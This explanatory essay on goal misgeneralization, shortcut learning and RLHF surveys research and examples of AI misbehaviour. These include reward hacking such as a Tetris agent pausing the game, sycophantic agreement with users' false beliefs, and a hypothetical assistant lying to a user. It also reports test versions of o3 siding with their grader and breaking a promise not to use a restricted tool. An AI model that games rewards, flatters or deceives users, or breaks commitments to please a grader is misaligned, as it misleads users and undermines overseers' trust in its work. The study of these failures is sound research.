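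Whether the classifier does "badly" depends on the standard of comparison. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never define "low reward". Shah and colleagues don't set a formal standard either, although two of their examples include a random policy for comparison. A reader had already made a similar complaint in a comment on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, whose definition of capability robustness requires an agent to perform "well" in new conditions without defining "well".

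This gap affects the standard examples. In the changed levels, Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun agent did poorly compared with a perfect agent, but slightly better than a crude program that mostly moved right. The snow detector might even do very well on new photographs from a place where wolves live in snow and huskies don't.

The premise about capabilities is the weakest. Shah and colleagues list the same capability, "image feature detection", for all their image classifiers. A classifier needs that capability even to detect snow, so having it doesn't show that the classifier can recognise a wolf.

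"Detect snow" also may not be the right description of what the classifier does. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture. "Detect a light area" may therefore fit better, and "give the answers that this classifier gives" fits perfectly. The word "non-trivial" presumably rules out that last description, but Shah and colleagues don't say which goals count as trivial. A tester could compare snow with white sand to find out which feature matters, but the result wouldn't show that the classifier has a goal.

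The final premise can mislead but can't be false, because it is a definition. People usually expect something with a goal to try another way of reaching it when the first one fails. If fog hides the snow, the classifier outputs "husky" and doesn't try another way to detect snow. Shah and colleagues are inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. But we can predict the classifier's outputs equally well by saying that its goal is to detect snow or that its rule uses snow.

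*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from behaviour or from a model's internal states. If so, calling the maze mouse goal-directed is also a choice of description. But some descriptions predict behaviour better than others. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall in CoinRun permeable, "go to the wall" and "go right" predicted different behaviour, and the agent went right.

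### Who passes the capability test?

On the available evidence, the snow detector doesn't pass this test. Ribeiro and colleagues trained only a simple classifier, which took its inputs from an early layer of an existing network. Retraining that classifier on better photographs to recognise wolves would mean redoing all of their training, so it would have no head start over a new classifier. The early layer may not even supply enough information to tell two such similar animals apart.

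The Waterbirds network could already detect the birds, and Kirichenko and colleagues got it to rely on them by retraining only its last layer.

The CoinRun agent clearly keeps the ability to jump and dodge enemies. But to get a coin in an arbitrary place, it must also notice the coin and sometimes turn back for it, and its training never required either. Shah and colleagues don't report a tuning test. They trained new agents on more varied levels, which shows that such agents can learn the task, but not that the original agent was close to learning it.

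Armstrong and colleagues came closer to a test by training their agent further with a reward for getting the coin. It improved, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Trinh and colleagues' results also suggest that the agent's network may not represent the coin. The coin agent, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, therefore passes the formal capability test less clearly than a bird classifier, which few people would call goal-directed.

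A lower standard could require only general skills such as jumping. The CoinRun agent would meet it, but so might the snow detector, which has a general skill at detecting image features. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues examined is a better example. Its network tracked the position of the cheese, so the agent had the relevant ability even in mazes where it went to the corner.

CoinRun probably seems such a clear case because the agent makes a long series of well-chosen moves that all take it towards the same wrong place.

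### The same detector in a drone

Suppose a wildlife agency uses the snow detector to label photographs. The program takes one picture at a time and outputs one word. It mislabels a husky on snow, then processes the next picture.

The agency then puts the same detector in a drone that delivers vaccine to wolves. The detector gives each part of the landscape a "wolf" score, and a route planner directs the drone to the place with the highest score. The drone flies around trees in its way and corrects its path when the wind blows it off course. If an empty snowfield has the highest score, the drone can reach it by many routes.

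The detector has the same weights and makes the same mistakes as before, so the shortcut is the same, but the system now uses the feature differently. In the labeller, snow determines a single answer, while in the drone, the position of the snow determines which of many actions the system takes, and the planner compensates for anything in the way. Describing the drone as trying to reach snow therefore lets us predict that it will fly past obstacles that nobody has put there yet. We couldn't predict which way it will turn at a tree just from knowing that its rule uses snow, unless we added that it is heading for the snow.

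A serious objection is that the drone may be trying to reach wolves and mistaking snow for them. A person who runs after a stranger, thinking it is a friend, doesn't have the goal of chasing strangers. Because a wrong goal and a false belief can produce the same behaviour, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) assesses an agent's behaviour relative to both its internal beliefs and the true state of its environment.

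One way to tell a mistaken belief from an unintended goal is to supply better information. If the drone had a heat camera and turned away whenever it found no warm animals in the snow, "mistaken belief" would be a good description. But this drone has only the detector and no separate information about wolves that could correct the mistake, so the two descriptions predict the same flights.

A hypothetical case from Shah and colleagues avoids this ambiguity. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life by booking restaurants. During the pandemic, it tries to get her to a restaurant by telling her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. It does this even though it knows she prefers video calls, so a mistake about what she wants can't explain its behavior.

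The three criteria give different results for these systems:

| System | Shah and colleagues: capable of the intended task, but does another | Langosco and colleagues: better explained as an agent | *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*: searches by an internal objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo labeller | Capability doubtful | No clear answer | No |
| CoinRun agent | Capability unproven | Probably | Unknown |
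| Drone | Capability doubtful | Yes | Yes, but people wrote the search |

The result for the drone in the first column is doubtful because the drone can fly anywhere but may still be unable to recognise a wolf. It isn't a mesa-optimizer, because that term covers only models that learned to search during training. But its planner ranks routes by a mistaken standard that came from training.

### A proposed formal link

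Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, try to connect spurious correlation with inner alignment through their definitions. They divide the information in an input *X* into a content feature *C*(*X*) and an environmental feature *Z*(*X*). Across environments *e*, the content feature keeps the same relation to the label *Y*, while the environmental feature does not:

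*P*(*Y* | *C*(*X*), *E* = *e*) is the same for every *e*;

*P*(*Y* | *Z*(*X*), *E* = *e*) differs between at least two environments.

For the wolf photographs, *C* would be the animal's body and *Z* the snow. Liu and colleagues take the base objective to be predicting *Y* from *X*, and write that predicting *Y* from *Z* is "precisely the mesa-objective that the model learns". On this account, spurious correlation is one trigger of inner misalignment, so methods against it should also help with inner misalignment.

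The same paper gives a better example of a formal link between spurious correlation and fairness. If *E* stands for a protected attribute such as race instead of an environment, and a prediction score replaces the feature, the condition on *C* becomes a known fairness condition, which requires that people with the same score have the same probability of the outcome in every group. Some methods for meeting one condition therefore apply directly to the other.

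Liu and colleagues argue for the link to inner alignment in prose, without offering an equivalent substitution, and their argument has two problems. First, a mesa-objective requires internal search, which image classifiers don't generally perform. Second, using snow to predict the label is a poor way of pursuing the base objective, not a different objective. A different objective would be something like reporting snow whether or not this matched the label.

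They acknowledge that reinforcement learning and language models don't fit the definition perfectly. In one of their examples, a driving assistant trained where traffic jams occur only in daylight may fail to predict a jam at night. Whether this prediction error becomes a wrong goal depends on what the assistant does with the prediction. They also suggest that methods against spurious correlation may help with deceptive alignment. This is more doubtful, because a deceptive system could represent every relevant feature correctly and still pursue an unintended goal.

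The more modest claim that spurious correlations can *cause* wrong goals has better support. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training and stops correlating with it later. Ngo and colleagues list spurious correlations between reward and features of the environment as one of three ways a system could acquire misaligned goals, along with consistent errors in the reward and a fixation on the mechanism that delivers it.

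### Does a wrong goal do more harm?

Langosco and colleagues think the distinction matters because a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states". They cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which models how pursuing an incomplete objective too hard can make things worse. An incompetent agent can do harm only by accident. Shah and colleagues' coloured spheres example fits this argument. The agent that followed a bad guide collected large penalties, while one that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

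Ngo and colleagues explain how improving an agent's predictions can increase the harm it does. A planning agent may use one model to predict the results of its actions and another to score them. If the scoring model is wrong, better predictions help the agent reach the wrong outcome. Suppose the vaccine drone navigates so poorly that it reaches its chosen snowfield, where there are never any wolves, on only 20 flights in 100. If better navigation raises this to 90, the agency loses 90 loads of vaccine in empty snow instead of 20.

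How bad the result can get also depends on what the environment allows. Touching the coin is the only thing that earns a reward in CoinRun, so an agent that misses it ends up with nothing, which is also what the designers would have got without an agent. Marklund and colleagues propose a scale that takes this into account. Its upper reference point is the *baseline value*, *V*_base, the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one is the *orthogonal value*, *V*_orth, the value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. For a number *η* between 0 and 1, performance *V* is *η*-catastrophic if

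*V* ≤ *η* *V*_orth + (1 − *η*) *V*_base.

In the gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of about 3.9 or below is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. The agent that followed a bad guide also falls below it, but the CoinRun agent never does, so an agent can meet the definition of goal misgeneralization without doing any harm.

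Incompetence can also do serious harm. Marklund and colleagues note that random actions could be very destructive in some environments, as they might be in the control room of a chemical plant. A classifier with no goal can do serious harm too if a hospital relies on it and it misses pneumonia. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze a system that strongly optimizes an objective people gave it. Their analysis applies to a learned goal only to the extent that the system pursues that goal just as hard, which nobody has shown for the agents in these games.

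## Reward hacking and learned reward models

In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent still learned the wrong target. Designers can also get the reward itself wrong, a mistake known as *reward misspecification*. A system trained on a faulty reward may score highly in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, which is called *reward hacking*. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, an algorithm meant to learn Tetris instead learned to pause the game so that it never lost.

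Geirhos and colleagues count this as shortcut learning, on the grounds that reward functions often contain unexpected shortcuts. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* does the same for language models, treating reward hacking in general as shortcut behaviour.

The Tetris program doesn't fit Geirhos and colleagues' definition very well, though. Under that definition, a shortcut passes the ordinary test but fails when the data change. The Tetris program did well only by its score, and it failed without any change in the data, since anybody who watched it during training would have seen a paused game.

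### Three objectives

Langosco et al. and Shah et al. distinguish the two problems. Shah et al. use three kinds of objective from Ortega et al. to do so. The *ideal* objective is what the designers have in mind. The *design* objective is what they build into training, such as a reward function. The *revealed* objective is what best describes the system's behaviour.

| | Ideal | Design | Revealed |
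|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris program | Play Tetris well | Don't lose | Don't lose |
| CoinRun agent, coin moved | Get the coin | Get the coin | Go right |

If the ideal and design objectives differ, there is an outer alignment problem, and reward hacking can follow. If the design and revealed objectives differ, the problem is goal misgeneralization. A system can have both problems. Shah and colleagues add that the revealed objective depends on the environment, so a system may have more than one. In the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "go right" described the agent's behavior equally well.

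In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization by how the bad behaviour scores under the reward used in training. A reward hacker scores well, as the agent that pauses Tetris does, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly, like the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and gets nothing.

The test depends on the reward the designers wrote as well as on what the agent does. Suppose they had rewarded the CoinRun agent for reaching the right-hand end because the coin was always there. The agent might have behaved identically before and after the coin moved, but it would have received full reward for running past the coin, so the diagnosis would be a misspecified reward. Langosco and colleagues accept that a poorly chosen reward that works in training but fails later can produce failures that look like goal misgeneralization.

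The test is harder to apply when the reward comes from people's judgements. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Its training may have included so few harmful questions that informative answers had always earned approval, which would make this goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the raters who compared answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the advice to a refusal, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters would have disagreed with one another, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

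### A classifier in place of the reward

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers ask raters to compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model* to predict these choices. It gives each response a score *r*. The probability that a rater prefers one response to the other is usually predicted from the difference between their scores, with the same formula that Brown and Young used for their maze agents' choices.

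Finally, the developers train the language model, here called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

A reward model is therefore much like the classifiers that label cows and camels, and it can fail in the same way. If the chosen responses in the training pairs tend to be longer, the reward model can predict many choices from length. It will also do well on held-out pairs, since the chosen responses tend to be longer there too.

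This reliance on length is a shortcut in the reward model and a misspecified reward for the policy, because the reward model's score is the policy's design objective. A policy that pads its answers scores well on its training reward, so by Langosco and colleagues' test this is reward hacking, not goal misgeneralization. Much of the disagreement about scope disappears once it is clear whether someone is describing the reward model or the policy.

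The problem is worse than in an ordinary classifier because the policy writes its own responses and can add any amount of the cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence on length and reports that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards longer answers in the preference data. Length is sometimes relevant, however, and two methods of making reward models less sensitive to it also made them worse at predicting preferences and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters wanted the longer response.

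### How a small tilt grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the amplification for *sycophancy*, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. They assume that training finds the best trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the original model. The trained policy π\* then reweights the original one, π, in a simple way:

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)),

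where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, and β the strength of the optimisation.

Suppose the original model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and that every agreeing response scores one point more than every correction. With β = 2, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model now agrees 76% of the time. If corrections score one point more instead, the same β reduces agreement to 5%. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed. If agreement scores one point more, a model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would rise to about 7%.

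When optimisation is strong, a few responses that agree with the user and score very highly can shift the policy towards agreement, even if corrections score higher on average.

To see how often real reward models have the harmful tilt, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a tilt towards agreement and fell on the others. The tilt predicted these changes even though it had been measured on a different model's responses.

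So these reward models favoured the truth on most prompts, and optimising against them still made the model more sycophantic on a large minority.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit that began with a reward and spread through several generations of models. After the company released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. The trend grew with GPT-5.4.

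The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which made them about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality called for playful language, which explained some of the difference.

OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin". This percentage doesn't measure how much the words raised the scores. So far, this is an ordinary case of a faulty reward. The designers wanted a playful style, but the reward also favored creature words, so the model produced them.

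But the habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, where that reward never applied. As goblins became more common in Nerdy samples during training, they became more common in the other samples by nearly the same proportion. This can be explained without any error in the reward for those other responses, because the model carried over a habit it had learned with the Nerdy instructions.

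After that, the two causes become hard to separate. OpenAI reused some model outputs as training examples for later models, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. By then the training data were also causing the problem, well outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and employees noticed at once how often it mentioned goblins.

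The spread of this verbal tic shows that a faulty reward in one place can cause a generalization failure somewhere else. Calling it goal misgeneralization would stretch the term, though, because a verbal tic is hardly a goal.

### Does more preference data help?

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. The policy can still learn to rely on a spurious cue. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) ask whether unlimited data would eliminate that reliance.

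The theory uses a simplified policy that scores each response by a weighted sum of features. Causal features determine how good the response is, and the others are spurious. Training can change only the weights, and the changes must be small enough that the curve relating scores to probabilities is close to a straight line.

With one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length, the result fits on a line. Let *m*_q and *m*_s be the average amounts by which the chosen response exceeds the rejected one in quality and in length. Scale both differences so that their average square is 1, and let ρ be the average of their product. After training on unlimited data, the weight that DPO has added to length is

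(2/β) · (*m*_s − ρ*m*_q) / (1 − ρ²),

where β now sets how closely the policy must stay to its starting point. Suppose ρ = 0.5, *m*_q = 0.02 and *m*_s = 0.03. Length then gets four times as much added weight as quality, although only quality matters.

Moya and colleagues' first main theorem states that, in general, training "generically" puts weight on spurious features if chosen and rejected responses differ in those features on average, or if spurious and causal features are correlated. The word "generically" allows for an important exception, which occurs in the example if *m*_s is 0.01. The two terms then cancel, and length gets no added weight. This happens when longer responses win only to the extent that they are better. Length keeps its weight when it helps predict the raters' choices even after accounting for quality, perhaps because of how the pairs were collected.

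The spurious weight does no harm as long as the correlation holds. Another theorem bounds how far performance can fall short of the best possible policy's after the correlations change. The bound has two terms. The first comes from having limited data and shrinks as the data grow, apart from a small remainder. The second comes from the difference between the training pairs and the new ones, and more pairs of the old kind don't reduce it. This result also assumes that the features and weights are bounded, and that the new pairs don't vary too much in directions about which the training pairs provided little information.

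The researchers then trained a small neural network, to which the theory doesn't strictly apply. When they reversed the spurious correlation, the network picked the better response only about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy stayed flat as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features, and to pick the "winner" at random. They call this *tie training*. If *m* is the difference between the model's scores for the two responses, the combined loss for one tie labelled both ways is proportional to

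ln(1 + e^(−*m*)) + ln(1 + e^*m*).

This is about 1.39 when *m* is 0 and 2.25 when *m* is 2, so training pushes *m* towards zero. Because the responses are equally good, only spurious features can make their scores differ, so training shrinks the weights on those features. The features don't have to be identified, provided that they vary within the ties.

The theory also gives the size of the effect in a simple case. If ties make up a quarter of the data, and the mean squared difference in spurious features is five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs, the spurious weights shrink to at most 37.5% of their former size. In the neural network, the same share of ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when the correlation was reversed, but only with a large training set.

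For a test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model that is small by current standards, the researchers invented descriptions of hotels. Price, distance, rating and amenities determined which of two hotels was better. Lobby size, building age and similar details did not, but in training they correlated almost perfectly with quality.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
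| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With less informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The informative ties had large differences in spurious details. Both sets of ties added the same amount of data, so the extra examples alone can't explain why one set did better in the reversed test.

Surprisingly, the model in the last row did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. A likely reason is that weak reliance on a perfectly reversed cue narrows the margin of every decision without changing any of them, while a random cue sometimes makes a close decision wrong.

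Hotels are a convenient test because the researchers decided which details mattered. In real preference data, good content and pleasing presentation are mixed together, and Moya and colleagues say that tests on natural data are still needed. Ties are also hard to identify. A commenter on the online post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* pointed out that developers can't observe which answers are good, only which look good after careful checking. The respondent conceded that tie training can't improve on that judgement. If a judge thinks that a flattering, mediocre answer is as good as a plain, excellent one, training on the pair teaches the model to make the same trade-off between quality and flattery.

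Some later work changes how the ties are labelled or chosen. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels every tie against the style that tends to win in the ordinary pairs, and weights the ties so that the average difference in style cancels out at the start of training. Unlike random labelling, this requires somebody to name the style first. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) covers how to choose ties when developers can use only a few.

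Which model wrote a response can itself be a cue. Developers sometimes take all the chosen responses from one model and all the rejected ones from another, so that they don't need a judge. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) finds that DPO does worse on such data than on pairs from a larger pool of models, apparently because the policy learns to recognise which model wrote a response. The paper calls this "reward hacking", although DPO doesn't use a separate reward model.

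### Planted cues that did little harm

An earlier experiment had less discouraging results. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted cues in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one dataset the correct answers contained an unnecessary date, and in another they were all numbers from 1 to 5. The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO, with a related preference method called KTO, and with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates good answers.

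More contamination often lowered accuracy, but some models improved. No method was best in every case. On questions about a document, supervised fine-tuning often scored about 40–48% and the preference methods about 30–34%. In arithmetic, the preference methods did better than supervised fine-tuning at both levels of contamination.

This doesn't contradict the hotel results, because the tests were different. Moya and colleagues reversed the cue, so a model relying on it would choose the wrong hotel. Shuieh and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on a wider range of questions, and a model can add a pointless date to an answer without making it wrong. There were also 162 trained models, the same as the number of combinations of model, dataset, method and contamination level, which suggests one run per combination. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be due to chance.

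### Why do models agree with mistakes?

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), sycophancy starts with raters who like responses that affirm their views. The reward model learns this association, and the policy exploits it. Moya and colleagues instead describe sycophancy as a failure that can occur "even without objective misspecification". *Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives a formal account of sycophancy that requires both biased feedback and a learner that can't represent honesty and agreement separately.

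Developers could distinguish these explanations by finding a real case where a model endorsed a mistake that it can correct when asked neutrally. They would show the endorsement and a correction to the raters, then to the reward model.

| Raters choose | Reward model scores higher | Where the problem arose |
|---|---|---|
| The endorsement | The endorsement | The raters' judgements |
| The correction | The endorsement | A shortcut in the reward model |
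| The correction | The correction | The policy's own generalization, or too little training |

For the policy, the first two rows are both cases of faulty feedback. A further check would be to correct the feedback and retrain. If the sycophancy then disappeared only in the kinds of conversation the new feedback covered, generalization would also be part of the problem.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's results are good evidence for faulty feedback, since real reward models scored the endorsement higher on many prompts. Their experiment doesn't separate the first row from the second, but they cite earlier work in which raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness. Raters may do this without enjoying flattery. A rater who is also the user may simply believe the same mistake, and the researchers conjecture that having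 people rate answers to their own questions makes models more sycophantic.

Other evidence suggests that models can learn to affirm users' false beliefs without faulty preference feedback. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a study in which developers fine-tuned models on conversations in a warmer style, without any preference training. Across five models, affirmation of users' false beliefs rose by about 40%. If the conversations didn't endorse falsehoods, this looks like misgeneralization, with the models learning agreement along with warmth.

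The most recent evidence comes from another paper led by Itai Shapira, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026). The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. They then added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied who made it. The models followed the user's claims, but followed the same claims far more often when they came from an apparently credible source such as an expert. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer.

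The researchers also told the models who would see the answer, either the user or only a private grader who scored factual correctness. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. A model that agreed in order to please the user should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that sycophancy is an excess of a useful behavior, revising an answer in light of new information. In a test that included both helpful and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus looks less sycophantic largely because it revises its answers less often. Removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy from two open models also made them less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

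This is strong evidence about what the models do now, but weaker evidence about how they came to do it. Raters who rewarded agreement could have taught a model to give users' claims too much weight, and the habit could then persist in front of a private grader, much as the goblins persisted without the Nerdy instructions. So the experiment counts against the idea that the models are pursuing the user's approval, but it doesn't rule out the feedback as a cause. Most plausibly, faulty feedback strengthens a tendency that models would have to some degree anyway. The experiments also concern only agreement about facts. Flattery may need a different explanation, since *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) finds that excessive agreement and excessive praise are separate behaviours.

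### Looking successful to the grader

A related worry is that models learn to make their work look successful, whether or not it is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies one form of this, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text describes a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers "4".

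To measure the tendency, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's training documents, graders reward a certain way of writing code, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the grader's preferred style, as described in its training documents, the model is following the grader over the other authority. Without the second authority, a model might use the grader's preferred style only because its training led it to treat that style as what users want too.

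They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more, while their responses to other authorities changed little. In one test of honesty, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then needed it to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. These were unfinished versions of an older model, so the results don't show how common the behaviour is in released systems.

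Højmark and colleagues distinguish *reward-seeking* of this kind from reward hacking. A model can exploit a loophole out of habit without representing a grader, for example by always skipping difficult software tests. A reward-seeker can also behave well if the grader is good.

Langosco and colleagues' diagnostic does not work well for a reward-seeking model, which scores well on its training reward wherever a grader is present. If the grader makes mistakes, the model's failures look like reward hacking. If the grader is perfect, the model does everything right in training but may still fail where nobody is grading, which would be goal misgeneralization. The model could have learned the same goal in both cases. Better feedback would remove the first kind of failure but might leave the second, and an ordinary test can't rule out the second because it also has a grader.
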